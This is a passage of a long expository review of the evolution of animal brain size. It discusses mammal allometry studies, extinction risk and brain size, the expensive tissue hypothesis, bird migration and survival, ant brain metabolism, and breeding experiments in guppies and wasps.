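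A change in body size alone can alter relative brain size, as it does in growing piglets. An article from Carleton University gives seals as a possible example. Their relative brain size may have dropped because selection favoured much larger bodies, without any loss of intelligence.

In *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, Smaers, Rothman and colleagues (2021) tried to separate changes in brain size from changes in body size, using 1,311 living and 107 extinct species. They found 29 points in the family tree where the relation between brain and body size changed, dividing mammals into 30 groups, each with its own straight line on logarithmic axes. Sixteen of these changes altered the slope of the line. On the ancestral line, with a slope of 0.51, a species twice as heavy as another has a brain about 42% heavier. For great apes and for seals and their relatives, with a slope of about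 0.23, the difference is only 17%.

The Natural History Museum's *Evolving a bigger brain isn't always about intelligence* quotes Anjali Goswami, one of the researchers on this work, as saying that where brain size seems to increase, "a lot of the time" evolution is really making bodies smaller. The published results are more mixed, as the five groups with the largest brains show.

| Group | Brain | Body |
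|---|---|---|
| Elephants | Grew a great deal | Grew, but less than the brain |
| Great apes | Grew | Grew |
| Humans and their extinct relatives | Grew | Shrank |
| Toothed whales | Shrank | Shrank faster |
| Dolphins | Grew | Shrank |

Brains got smaller only in the toothed whales, and Smaers and colleagues warn that even this depends on how one interprets the whale fossils. Across mammals, they found that average brain size changed more readily than average body size. So shrinking bodies help explain a few famous cases, but they don't fully account for the growth of mammal brains.

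The study also found that bats, marsupials, rats and mice, and the group that includes shrews and hedgehogs all moved from the ancestral line to lower ones, mostly because their brains shrank relative to their bodies. By the fitted equations, a 20 g bat has a brain of about 0.44 g, compared with about 0.94 g for an animal of that weight on the ancestral line. These groups contain a large share of all mammal species. If the fits are right, the lowest relative brain sizes fell as the highest rose, as one would expect if mammals were spreading out in both directions.

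The curve also complicates this result, because the small-brained groups consist mostly of small animals. A curve that is steeper at low weights predicts smaller brains for them without any special change in their history. Venditti and colleagues found that heavier orders have shallower slopes, as the curve predicts, and that a single curve fitted the data much better than separate straight lines for each order.

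Baker and colleagues then compared individuals within 376 vertebrate species and found that brain size rises less steeply with body size in larger-bodied species. Once they allowed for this, the curve across species disappeared, which suggests that it comes from how individuals vary rather than from which species were sampled.

This is a serious problem for the 30 lines, but it may not rule them out. Venditti and colleagues compared their curve with one line per order, while many of the lines that Smaers and colleagues drew divide a single order, such as the primates, into several groups. Squirrels and tree shrews are also small, yet they stayed on the ancestral line.

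Even correct data on how brains and bodies grew can lead to wrong conclusions about intelligence. A polar bear and a California sea lion weigh about the same, and the bear's brain is twice as large. But Smaers and colleagues report that the sea lion has 3.6 times as much tissue in regions linked to higher cognition, relative to the regions for basic bodily and sensory functions. Some early whales had larger brains than later toothed whales but relatively smaller cerebral hemispheres.

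### A trend in three orders

To test the Marsh–Lartet rule, Venditti and colleagues first estimated how fast relative brain size changed on each branch of the mammal family tree, then added up the change along the path from the common ancestor to each living species. Species with more total change would have larger brains, on average, if most of the change was upwards, but not if increases and decreases were equally common.

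Across all mammals, species whose lineages had undergone more evolutionary change had larger brains, but this was due to primates, carnivores and rodents, the only three orders with a trend of their own. The relationship was about twice as steep in primates and carnivores as in rodents. The overall result alone would seem to confirm the Marsh–Lartet rule, even though most orders showed no such trend.

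Primates look like the best case for a driven trend. The researchers estimated the brain and body weights of ancestors, so they could compare ancestors with descendants roughly as McShea did. Brains grew on more than 80% of primate branches, while bodies grew on fewer than 65%. Shrinking bodies therefore can't account for most of the rise in relative brain size, which went on for over 55 million years. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size changed 23 times as fast as the background rate for mammals. In bats it changed unusually slowly, perhaps because flight limits how heavy a brain can be.

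These ancestors were reconstructed from a family tree, not measured from dated skulls. Such estimates are least reliable when a trend is present, because the ancestors may have looked unlike any of their living descendants. Building the estimated trends into the reconstruction helps, but it also means the counts of branches aren't fully independent evidence for the trend. More primate skulls from the time these ancestors lived would be a better check.

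Evidence of a driven trend would not show what caused it. Venditti and colleagues mention group living, diet, longer investment by mothers and the use of vision to guide grasping hands as possible reasons why primates were different. Several of these would affect how easily an animal could sustain a large brain, as well as how much it would benefit from one. Most orders show no such trend, so the cause in primates was not one that acts on all mammals.

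### Whether brains helped lineages survive

Average brain size might also rise without any species evolving a larger brain, if small-brained species die out more often. Mass extinctions are a natural place to look for this.

The University of Edinburgh's announcement *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) reports the team's view that big brains did not help our ancestors survive the end-Cretaceous extinction, and would probably have been a handicap because they use so much energy. The study it describes supports a narrower claim: placental mammals spread and diversified after the extinction without relatively larger brains, so they didn't need them for that.

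Nobody has tested whether large brains helped species survive the disaster itself. To do so, researchers would have to take species that lived just before the asteroid struck and compare the brains of those that died out with the brains of those that survived. Bertrand and colleagues instead compared average brain sizes in different periods, and many of their Paleocene animals lived millions of years after the impact. Those averages could have come out the same whether large brains helped survival, harmed it or made no difference.

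The extinctions of the late Quaternary, roughly the last 115,000 years, are a better test. Many of the largest land mammals, including mammoths and giant ground sloths, died out as the climate fluctuated and human hunters spread. Dembitzer and colleagues compared the endocasts of 50 extinct species with those of 291 living ones.

They found that the living species had brains 83% larger than the extinct ones when they allowed only for body weight. The gap fell to 53% when they also allowed for differences between orders, and to 14% when they allowed for the whole family tree. Much of the 83% difference therefore arose because orders with small brains, such as the one that contains sloths, lost many of their species. The 14% figure is the fairest because it comes closest to comparing species with their own relatives.

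The researchers also tried to predict which species had died out. Body weight alone predicted this well, with heavier species more likely to disappear. Adding brain size clearly improved the model, though the share of variation it explained rose only from 81% to 84%. By the model's estimates, a brain 14% larger than that of another species with the same body weight cut the odds of extinction by a little under half. That is a large effect for a modest difference, but the estimate is based on only 50 extinct species and has a wide margin of error.

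The pattern is easiest to see by comparing the largest species each order lost with the largest it kept. The weights below cover only the species in the sample.

| Order | Largest extinct species | Largest living species | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroos, wombats and relatives | 1,000 kg | 45 kg | 22 |
| Sloths and anteaters | 4,600 kg | 24 kg | 192 |
| Armadillos and relatives | 1,500 kg | 7 kg | 214 |
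| Elephants and relatives | 11,000 kg | 3,900 kg | 2.8 |
| Carnivores | 720 kg | 211 kg | 3.4 |

The three orders at the top have relatively small brains, and almost none of their giants survived. But these giants lived mainly in Australia and the Americas, where people arrived late and animals had no experience of human hunters. The models included body weight, order and ancestry but not continent, so it is hard to tell how much these extinctions were due to small brains and how much to where the animals lived.

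Curvature could matter here too, because the extinct species were heavier on average. The gap is only 14%, so correcting for the curve might reduce it noticeably.

Still, this is decent evidence that large-brained mammals were less likely to go extinct, at least in this episode. It also counts against the idea that slow reproduction always outweighs the benefits of a large brain, since large-brained species usually breed slowly yet survived better than expected.

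Dembitzer and colleagues found no sign that brains had evolved faster in the species that survived. They conclude that large brains had evolved long before, for other reasons, and turned out to be useful when the climate changed and hunters arrived.

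## Comparisons among living animals

Biologists can test more directly in living animals than in fossils whether a larger brain means having less of something else, and whether it helps an animal survive. Fossils show the size of a brain but very little about how its owner lived. With living species, biologists can also weigh the other organs, count the eggs and find out how many adults die each year.

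### Why relatives don't count separately

Researchers using the comparative method look for traits that occur together across species. If species with large brains tend to have short guts, for example, a trade-off may have shaped both. Such correlations can mislead, however, because species inherit most of their traits from common ancestors. Suppose ten species of parrot all have large brains and long lives, while ten species of grouse all have small brains and short lives. The twenty species would show a strong correlation even if the large brain and the long life had each evolved only once, in an ancestor of the parrots, and for unrelated reasons.

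Biologists correct for this with a family tree, usually built from DNA. In the simplest model, a trait drifts at random along every branch, and two species share whatever changes happened before their lineages split. The expected correlation between them is

correlation = λ × (time their lineages shared) / (total time since the root of the tree)

The factor λ (lambda) runs from 0, for a trait in which related species are no more alike than unrelated ones, to 1, for a trait in which species are alike in proportion to the evolutionary history they share. If a tree goes back 50 million years and two lineages shared the first 45 million, their expected correlation is 0.9 when λ is 1. Ten species that are all this closely related provide about as much information on their group's average as 1.1 unrelated species would.

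The correction can change a result a great deal. In Dembitzer and colleagues' work, it removed most of the gap in brain size between living and recently extinct mammals. But it can't show that a correlation is causal or account for a trait that nobody measured.

### Guts, fat and eggs

Fish have provided the best support for Aiello and Wheeler's idea that a smaller gut offsets the energy used by a larger brain. Tsuboi, Husby and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative support for the expensive tissue hypothesis*, studied the cichlids of Lake Tanganyika, a family that has split into many species with very different diets. Fish are a useful test because their bodies use less than a tenth as much energy as those of mammals or birds, while their brain tissue uses about the same amount. These cichlids' brains make up only 0.07% of their body weight, so a trade-off among them would show that the effect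 isn't limited to big-brained animals.

The researchers weighed the brains and measured the uncoiled intestines of 490 fish from 54 species. Closely related species had similar brain weights (λ = 0.96), so the researchers needed to correct for shared ancestry. They also allowed for body weight, sex, diet and the depth at which each species lives. Diet matters because fish that eat algae need long guts whatever the size of their brains.

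Species with longer guts had smaller brains. The relationship is statistically clear but looks small. If the fitted slope is taken at face value, a species with a gut twice as long has a brain about 1% lighter. Species with larger brains also laid larger eggs and cared for their young for longer, but they didn't lay fewer eggs.

Outside fish, studies have mostly not found a trade-off between brain and gut size. According to Tsuboi and colleagues, a large 2011 comparison of mammals by Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler didn't find one. That study did find a trade-off between brain size and stored fat. Both can help an animal survive a lean season, fat by providing reserves and a larger brain by helping it find food that others miss.

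*Within species support for the expensive tissue hypothesis* (Tsuboi, Shoji and colleagues, 2016) offers a hint of the same trade-off within a single species, the Pacific seaweed pipefish. The researchers dissected 60 fish from a bay in Japan. Male pipefish carry the embryos in a pouch, while females keep producing eggs. Among the 20 females, those with larger brains had less fat around their organs. The males showed no such pattern, whether or not they were carrying embryos, and neither sex showed a trade-off between brain and gut.

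Females had much less fat than males, so the energy demands of a large brain may be visible only in animals that are already short of energy. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers compared brains with several organs in three groups of fish. With more than a dozen such comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about one time in ten.

Trade-offs within a species are also hard to see because some individuals get more food than others. A well-fed fish can grow more of everything, even though energy used for one organ can't be used for another. In the pipefish, females with large ovaries also had large livers and kidneys. Failing to find a trade-off between individuals is therefore weak evidence that brains use little energy. The same problem arises across species if some have richer food than others.

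### Who feeds a growing brain

A young animal has to fuel its brain long before that brain is much help in finding food. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* argues that large brains could evolve only where parents provided the extra energy, through large eggs, pregnancy, milk or food brought to the nest.

In a comparison of 1,176 bird species, larger brains evolved together with longer periods of feeding by parents. Species whose chicks hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food have larger adult brains for their body size than species whose chicks find their own food from the day they hatch. The helpless chicks' brains finish growing by the time they leave the nest. Among mammals, species in which fathers help to feed or carry the young tend to have larger brains. Help from other group members has a weaker link to brain size, perhaps because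 the number of helpers varies and a mother can't rely on them.

The bird comparison also raised a problem for the social-brain hypothesis. Once the researchers allowed for parental feeding, the links between brain size and group size, lasting social bonds and ecological niche almost disappeared. One possible reason is that parental feeding is easier to measure accurately than social life, so the analysis may attribute some of the effect of social life to feeding. Even so, the result suggests that many of the older correlations are less secure than they looked.

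Better-fed young can grow larger brains, and larger-brained adults may be better at feeding their young. This feedback could keep enlarging brains for a while, but only in lineages whose parents already feed their young, which excludes most fish because they give their young nothing beyond the yolk.

### Whether larger brains keep animals alive

According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, larger brains help animals survive new or changing conditions. People have unintentionally tested this many times by releasing animals where their species had never lived. In a global record of 645 attempts to introduce 195 bird species, species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, even after accounting for how much effort people put into each introduction. *Extended parental provisioning* cites similar findings for mammals, and for reptiles and amphibians.

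These introductions are the closest thing to an experiment in this area because the birds faced a new environment. However, people chose which species to release and where, so the introductions were not a proper experiment.

If the hypothesis is right, larger-brained species should also die less often in their ordinary surroundings. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) collected adult death rates for 303 wild populations of 224 bird species, from the tropics to the polar regions, and found that species with relatively larger brains had lower death rates. For example, about half of all spruce grouse die in an average year, compared with about 10% of cockatoos (Harvard Gazette, *big brains better for birds*, 2007).

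Those two birds differ in many ways besides their brains, which is why the larger sample matters. Sol and colleagues had no brain weights for 40 of the species and used averages from close relatives instead, but leaving those species out made little difference to the results. Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, found that larger brains also went with longer maximum lifespans across 384 species.

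It is less certain that the large brains cause the long lives, because a long life also makes learning more worthwhile and so could favour a large brain. Both effects may occur.

Comparing individuals of the same species would avoid some of this difficulty. A Finnish study, *Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey*, looked at 486 small birds over two winters to see which ones pygmy owls caught. Birds with larger heads, a good guide to brain size, escaped more often, but only when the risk from owls was high. This suggests that the benefit of a larger brain can vary from one winter to the next. However, the larger-headed birds may have escaped because they were better fed, and so faster or stronger.

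Among birds, large brains are more common where conditions vary. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016) found this across more than 1,200 species in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, but they could not rule out that the birds already had large brains when they moved into such places. There are also clear exceptions, such as grouse, which have relatively small brains but live all year in cold, seasonal habitats (*Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*). A large brain is evidently only one way to survive in a harsh and changeable place.

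### Longer lives, slower recovery

*Slowly but Surely*, a study of survival in primates, found that more of the young survived in large-brained species. This is surprising because these species breed late, which should mean that more of their young die before breeding. Brain size had about twice as strong an effect on the survival of the young as adult body weight did.

So a larger brain may not reduce the number of surviving young a female leaves over her lifetime, yet it still slows the population down. A formula shows why:

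yearly growth factor ≈ R^(1/T)

Here R is the average number of daughters per female that survive to breed, and T is the length of a generation in years. In an invented example, a small-brained and a large-brained species both have an R of 1.5, but a generation takes 3 years in the first and 10 in the second. The small-brained population can grow by about 14% a year and the large-brained one by only 4%. To match the faster rate, large-brained females would need an average of 3.9 daughters that survive to breed.

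Suppose a bad winter kills half the small-brained animals but only 30% of the large-brained ones, which find food the others miss. The small-brained species needs about 5 years to recover and the large-brained species about 9. If bad winters come every 20 years, both recover fully, and the large-brained population fluctuates less. If they come every 6 years, the small-brained species still recovers, but the large-brained one ends each cycle about 11% smaller than it began.

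Whether a large brain helps a species last therefore depends partly on how often disasters occur. The evidence that larger-brained primates and birds have more stable populations fits the case where disasters are rare. Steady hunting or habitat loss is closer to the case where they are frequent, because losses continue and slow breeders have no time to replace them. Even so, large-brained mammals survived the late Quaternary extinctions somewhat better than expected.

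The timing of births also affects selection within a population. When numbers are growing, a female who leaves two surviving daughters early does better than one who leaves two late, because her daughters start having daughters sooner. The two do equally well when numbers are steady. Animals that often recolonise empty ground should therefore be under more pressure to breed fast, and a brain that delays breeding is a bigger handicap for them.

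### Birds that leave for the winter

Migration gives some of the best evidence that selection can favour a smaller brain. Birds in seasonal places can either cope with the winter or migrate. In *Evolutionary Divergence in Brain Size between Migratory and Resident Birds*, Sol, Garcia and colleagues (2010) compared 600 species of passerines, the order that includes songbirds, and found that those that migrate further have smaller brains for their body size. The pattern also held in a more consistent sample of 351 of these species, for which a single researcher had measured the brain cavity by filling 4,053 museum skulls with lead shot.

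The researchers also reconstructed the likely order of events on the passerine family tree. The first passerines probably had large brains and did not migrate. In the best-supported history, some large-brained lineages began to migrate and their brains then shrank. The opposite order, which would be expected if birds migrated because their brains were too small to get them through the winter, had almost no support. Such reconstructions depend heavily on the model, but the researchers did test which change came first, which most comparative studies don't do.

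Migration could shrink the brain by using up energy or by leaving too little time for the young to develop. The researchers used path analysis, which separates the part of a correlation that runs through other measured traits from the part that doesn't. Incubation time, metabolic rate, body weight and latitude explained less than a third of the link between migration and brain size. The rest, over 68%, counts as a direct effect of migration.

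"Direct" here means only that the effect didn't pass through any of the traits in the model. It may still pass through something else, such as the size of other organs. Sol and colleagues suggest that migrants have less use for learning, because what a bird learns in one place soon stops being useful and may even be dangerous in the next. Some evidence suggests that migratory passerines explore less and invent fewer new ways of feeding. Migrants may do better with inborn habits, as the fixed animal did in the berry example when learning wasn't worthwhile.

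The 68% is also a share of a weak correlation, since migration distance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in brain size left after allowing for body weight. The link was strong in some families, such as the Old World warblers, weak in finches and absent in crows. That fits Hooper and colleagues' finding that, in crows and their relatives, the link with movement appeared under some measures of the environment but not others.

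A smaller brain needn't be worse at everything. Among dark-eyed juncos, a North American songbird, those that migrate have more densely packed neurons in the hippocampus than those that don't. Selection may have preserved or improved the part of the brain that migrants need while the rest shrank.

### When quick learners die sooner

Intelligence can also harm an animal through the behaviour it leads to. Nautilus' *The Virtue of Being Simple* (2026) describes a study of pheasants by psychologists at the University of Exeter. The birds learned an association, such as which of two colours had food under it, and then had to learn the reverse. Researchers treat speed at this task as a sign of flexible intelligence. The chicks that learned the reversal faster were less likely to survive.

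The researchers think the most likely explanation is where the pheasants lived. Food in these managed landscapes was easy to find and always in the same places. Birds that stuck to one feeder ate well and covered little ground, so they met fewer predators than birds that kept trying alternatives. This explanation doesn't depend on how much energy the brain uses.

This explanation is a reasonable guess, but the survival result alone doesn't prove it. Slow reversers might have been calmer or more cautious, and caution could have saved them. Flexibility also had unusually little benefit in this setting. In a year when the feeders were empty, the quick learners might well have survived better.

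Studies of other species have found different results. Nautilus also mentions mouse lemurs, small primates in which performance on cognitive tests predicts survival, and fish in which fast learners breed more successfully. But in bumblebees, better learning went with shorter lives. A general rule about intelligence and survival would be hard to draw from these results.

### Small brains and cheap brains

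Most of these comparisons have used brain size as a proxy for energy use, but brain size does not always predict energy use. In *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026) measured both in workers from 11 species of *Pogonomyrmex*, a group of American ants that gather seeds. They removed the brains intact, placed them in a nutrient solution and recorded how fast the brains used oxygen. They also recorded how much carbon dioxide whole ants gave off at rest.

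In *P. huachucanus*, one of the species with the smallest workers, the brain used 38% of the resting ant's energy, well above the human figure. The share was 29% in two other small species and only 6% in *P. rugosus*, which has the largest workers. Small ants have larger brains relative to their bodies, and each gram of brain also uses more energy, up to ten times as much as in the largest species.

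Weight can therefore be a poor guide to running costs:

| Species | Brain weight (mg) | Energy use (millionths of a watt) | Watts per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P. occidentalis* | 0.114 | 1.76 | 15.4 |
| *P. rugosus* | 0.229 | 1.64 | 7.2 |

The *P. rugosus* brain is twice as heavy but uses slightly less energy. The human brain uses 11.2 watts per kilogram, which is between the figures for the other two.

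Species on the more recent branches of the family tree had brain tissue that used less energy per gram. Perl and colleagues interpret this as evidence that selection reduced the energy that brain tissue uses. If they are right, selection can reduce a brain's energy use without making it smaller, and studies that only weigh brains would miss this.

The trend is hard to separate from body size, though. Ants with larger workers had brain tissue that used less energy per gram, and the species with the largest workers belong to one of the recent branches. Workers may have evolved larger bodies, and energy use per gram may have fallen as a result, as it does in many animals. The researchers found no significant tendency for closely related species to have similar body weights, which would count against this explanation, but a sample of 11 species is large enough to detect only a strong tendency.

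With so few species, a few changes early in the evolutionary tree could produce the whole pattern. A species on an early branch has also been evolving for just as long as the others, so its high-energy brain may be recent rather than inherited from a common ancestor. The study covered about a third of the known North American species, so the obvious next step is to measure the rest and compare species whose workers are the same size. The researchers also didn't test the ants' behaviour, so it would help to find out whether brains that use less energy work as well.

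Small workers have to find seeds, navigate and defend the nest, just as large ones do. Perl and colleagues suggest that small brains may need to use more energy per gram to do the same tasks. Species with bigger colonies had heavier brains, but only because their workers were bigger, so social life didn't predict larger brains for their body size.

Birds can have a lot of ability in a light brain. *Bird brains* describes work by Olkowicz and colleagues, who counted the neurons in the brains of parrots and songbirds, including crows. These brains held about twice as many neurons as primate brains of similar weight, and a larger share of them lay in the forebrain, which takes part in learning and decisions. The neurons are smaller and closer together, which may let signals travel between them faster. A heavy head is a serious drawback for a flying animal, so selection seems to have favoured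 more neurons per gram.

Comparing brains by weight can therefore badly underrate birds relative to mammals. A light brain full of neurons saves a bird weight in flight, but each neuron still needs energy, and among the harvester ants the smallest workers had the brain tissue that used the most energy per gram.

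## Breeding experiments on brain size and learning

Large-brained birds tend to live longer, but comparing species can't show whether their brains are the reason. Breeding experiments give better evidence of cause because the researchers decide which animals reproduce. They breed some lines from one population for larger brains and others for smaller ones, and keep all the animals in the same conditions. If the two kinds of line then differ in lifespan or number of young, the breeding is probably responsible.

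Differences between large-brained and small-brained lines may still have causes other than brain size. A gene that enlarges the brain may have separate effects elsewhere in the body. Each line also descends from a small number of parents, so lines drift apart by chance, and breeders keep several of each kind to guard against this. With three pairs of lines, a trait that drifted at random would still differ in the same direction in all three pairs one time in four. Agreement among the pairs therefore makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

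### Breeding guppies for brain size

The best-known experiment used guppies, small freshwater fish from Trinidad. In *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred them for large or small brains relative to their bodies. The stock descended from more than 500 wild fish.

Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the researchers let each pair produce at least two broods first. They calculated the difference between each parent's brain weight and the weight expected for its body length, then added the two parents' differences. Offspring of the top fifth of pairs founded the next large-brained generation, and offspring of the bottom fifth founded the next small-brained one. The researchers did this in three separate populations of 75 pairs each, which gave three large-brained and three small-brained lines.

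The lines quickly diverged in relative brain size, differing by 9% after two generations and by 13.8% in a sample of males from the third. By the fifth generation, relative brain size differed by 15.4% and the number of neurons by 11.9%. Adult body size stayed the same, so the divergence came from changes in brain size.

In guppies bred for brain size, large-brained females did better in a learning test, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring. The researchers later estimated the reduction in offspring at about 15%. The expensive-tissue hypothesis predicts the smaller guts, and this result is better evidence for it than a correlation across species because the breeders had selected only for brain size. National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* quotes Aiello, who co-authored the hypothesis, as "a bit concerned with extending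 the conclusion beyond guppies". She wanted similar work in mammals such as mice, to find out how general the trade-off between brain and gut is. Her caution seems right, since most comparisons outside fish have not found this trade-off.

According to Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019), in *Large brains, short life*, large-brained guppies eat no more than small-brained ones and digest their food no better. Small-brained young grow faster, although the adults end up the same size. This suggests that large-brained fish divert energy from growth and reproduction to their brains, but the team had not yet measured how much energy the two kinds of fish use.

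The guppy experiment also had no unselected lines, so the 15% gap in offspring could mean that a larger brain reduces the number of young, that a smaller brain increases it, or both. Which explanation is correct makes no difference to selection between the two kinds of fish, but it does matter for whether ordinary guppies would benefit from larger brains.

### Did the larger brains learn better?

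In the learning test, the researchers put a card with two symbols on one side of a female's tank and a card with four on the other. They gave food only beside one of the two numbers. After training, they put up the cards without food and noted which side she swam to first. Large-brained females chose correctly more often.

The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that this showed better learning. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) answered their objections in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. One objection was that small-brained fish might not have eaten during training and so had nothing to learn from. The team replied that the fish got no other food and that every fish ate every day. Another was that large-brained fish might be hungrier and so more motivated. In a separate trial with 24 females, however, the large-brained ones were no keener to eat a new kind of food.

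Healy and Rowe also suggested that large-brained females might prefer one number of symbols. The team had tested untrained females from the same lines and found no significant difference in preference. The last objection was that large-brained fish might notice the cards more, because the part of their brain that handles vision is larger. The team replied that this part takes up the same share of the brain in both kinds of fish.

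The answer about eating is convincing, but the one about vision is weaker, because a region that takes up the same share of a larger brain still contains more tissue. Temperament is another possible explanation, since large-brained guppies explore more and have a weaker hormonal response to stress.

Later tests answered some of these doubts. In *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) trained males to navigate a maze to reach a female, and the large-brained males learned the route faster. Hunger can't explain that result, but a greater tendency to explore might.

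The most demanding test gave a mixed result. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 females to push aside a red or a yellow disc to reach a brine shrimp. Only one colour would move, and the researchers put food under both so that the females could not choose by smell. After 30 trials over five days, the researchers switched which colour would move, and they repeated this for a total of ten switches. An animal that grasps the principle should adapt faster with each switch.

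Large-brained and small-brained females learned the original colour about equally well, with 98% and 93% correct on the last day. If calmness or hunger had raised all the large-brained females' scores, the gap here might have been clearer, though scores this high leave little room for one.

Both the large-brained and the small-brained fish got worse at switching, so a larger brain had not helped them work out a rule. On the last day after the tenth switch, the large-brained females were right 68% of the time and the small-brained females 63%, when guessing would give 50%.

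Within each five-day round, however, the scores of large-brained females rose more steeply. They made more mistakes on the first trial after a switch and then caught up. Boussard and colleagues interpret the early mistakes as better memory for the previously correct colour, and the catching up as faster learning. This is plausible, but a fish slow to give up an old habit would make the same early mistakes. Over all the trials, brain size made no significant difference to how often the females chose correctly.

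An earlier test with the same lines, cited by Boussard and colleagues, found that large-brained guppies did better at reversal learning. Mice bred for larger brains also did better in a 1970 study. On balance, a larger brain probably helps guppies modestly with some harder tasks. But overlapping teams ran all these guppy tests on the same lines, so results from another laboratory with new lines would be very useful.

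### Guppies and a predator

In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether larger brains help guppies escape predators. They built six artificial streams of about three square metres each, with shallow ends where a predator couldn't hunt. Each stream held 800 tagged adult guppies that had never met a predator, split evenly by sex and brain size. After the fish had settled in, the team added one pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream and counted the survivors weekly for 13 weeks.

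| Alive after 13 weeks with a predator | Small-brained | Large-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 43.6% | 50.2% |
| Males | 40.0% | 38.3% |

Large-brained females were about 15% more likely than small-brained ones to be alive at the end, and on average they survived 13.5% longer. Starvation probably doesn't explain the difference, because all the fish had plenty of food. Old age probably doesn't either, because 95% of 360 parents that the team kept in safe tanks were still alive at one year old, with no difference by brain size.

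Among males, the small difference in survival between the large-brained and small-brained fish could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that colour cancelled out any benefit of a larger brain, since large-brained males in these lines are more colourful, and colourful males attract predators as well as mates. Other work on guppies makes this plausible, but the team did not check whether the most colourful males died first.

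A rough calculation shows how close the balance is for females. Suppose that the number of young a female produces is proportional to how long she lives. A large-brained female who lives 13.5% longer but produces 15% fewer young would then leave

1.135 × 0.85 ≈ 0.96

times as many as a small-brained one. Given the uncertainty in both figures, either kind could be ahead. More predators would tip the balance towards larger brains, and fewer would tip it towards smaller ones. Kotrschal and colleagues expect much the same in the wild, with small brains doing well where food is plentiful and predators are rare.

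These fish had been bred to differ in brain size, so the result may not apply to the smaller differences found in an ordinary population. Vega-Trejo, Vila-Pouca and colleagues (2022), in *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, studied guppies not bred for brain size. They put 180 fish of one sex in a tank with a pike cichlid and waited until only about 15% were left. Because the mere presence of a predator can change how a guppy's brain grows, they also kept other guppies behind clear walls in the same tank for the same weeks. These fish could see and smell the predator but were safe from it.

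Among large females, the fish that survived exposure to pike cichlids had larger brains than the protected fish. Among small females, the survivors had relatively smaller brains, and in males there was no difference. The strength of the effect among females also varied between repeats of the experiment. If the cichlids had mainly caught the fish with smaller brains, the survivors should have had larger brains at every body size.

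Findings from other species are also inconsistent. Vega-Trejo and colleagues cite research on Trinidadian killifish, whose males have evolved smaller brains in places with predators. A larger brain can evidently help a fish escape predators, but predation doesn't reliably select for larger brains.

### Shorter lives in safe tanks

Predators often kill guppies long before they can die of old age. To study how brain size affects ageing itself, Kotrschal and colleagues kept 60 guppies in separate tanks, with plenty of food and no predators, and waited for them to die. They excluded two fish that jumped out of their tanks.

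Small-brained fish lived 1,274 days on average, 22% longer than the large-brained fish, which lived 1,044. The difference appeared in both sexes and in all three pairs of lines. Lines bred in the same direction had similar lifespans, which makes chance drift a less likely explanation, though each line contributed only about ten fish.

This seems to contradict the comparisons in which large-brained birds live longer. Both findings can be true if a large brain helps an animal avoid accidents, hunger and predators while its body wears out sooner. A safe tank has few of these dangers, so a large brain can do little there to prolong life. Kotrschal and colleagues suspect that large-brained guppies devote fewer resources to maintaining their bodies, citing their earlier finding that these fish have a weaker innate immune response, the body's fast, general defence against infection. This may make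 little difference in clean tanks, but wild fish face more parasites and disease.

Faster ageing may matter less to selection than it seems. In the streams, more than half the guppies died within 13 weeks of the predator's arrival, so few fish in such places would live long enough for the difference in ageing to show. The shorter natural lifespan should matter more where predators are rare, but a larger brain is also less useful as a defence there.

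### Wasps with larger heads

Insects offer a useful comparison because their brains are so small. *Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp one to two and a half millimetres long, lays its eggs in fly pupae. In *No gains for bigger brains*, van der Woude, Groothuis and Smid (2019) bred this wasp for head width relative to body length, which they could measure on living wasps. They kept three lines for large heads, three for small heads and three with mothers chosen at random. For 25 generations, they bred each selected line from the ten most extreme of 50 females.

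The wasps responded to selection much more slowly than the guppies. Realised heritability is the share of the difference between chosen parents and their population that reappears in the offspring. Van der Woude and colleagues put it at 0.07 for the wasps and 0.48 for the guppies. They suggest that very small brains may have little room to change, because larger ones use too much energy and smaller ones work too poorly. They also cite work that traced the guppies' difference in brain size to the activity of a single gene, which could have made it easier to select for.

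In the 33rd generation, the researchers measured the volume of neuropil, the tissue in which neurons connect to one another.

| Wasps bred for | Neuropil (million cubic micrometres) |
|---|---|
| Small heads | 9.27 |
| Nothing (random mothers) | 10.70 |
| Large heads | 10.75 |

The large-headed wasps had 16% more neuropil than the small-headed ones but no more than the unselected wasps, so breeding for small heads had clearly shrunk the brain. Breeding for large heads had mainly shortened the body, which left the brain large for the wasps' size. With only nine brains of each kind, the experiment could have missed an increase of a few per cent in the large-headed wasps' neuropil.

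To test memory, the researchers let wasps lay eggs in fly pupae for an hour in the presence of vanilla or chocolate scent. They then offered the wasps both scents one, three and five days later. The large-headed and small-headed wasps remembered equally well, and both did better than the unselected ones.

Nobody knows why breeding for either larger or smaller heads improved memory. Handling may explain it, because the researchers sedated and measured the selected lines in every generation but not the unselected ones. Whatever the cause, the unselected wasps are a less reliable control. Comparing the large-headed and small-headed lines is more reliable, because both had the same treatment.

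A larger brain need not mean better memory if selection enlarges a part that isn't involved in memory. In the large-headed wasps, the regions involved in memory took up their usual share of the brain, but the antennal lobes, which process smell, took up a larger share than before. These wasps might therefore have had a keener sense of smell, but the researchers did not test this. "No gains" in the title is a bit strong, because the study tested only one kind of memory.

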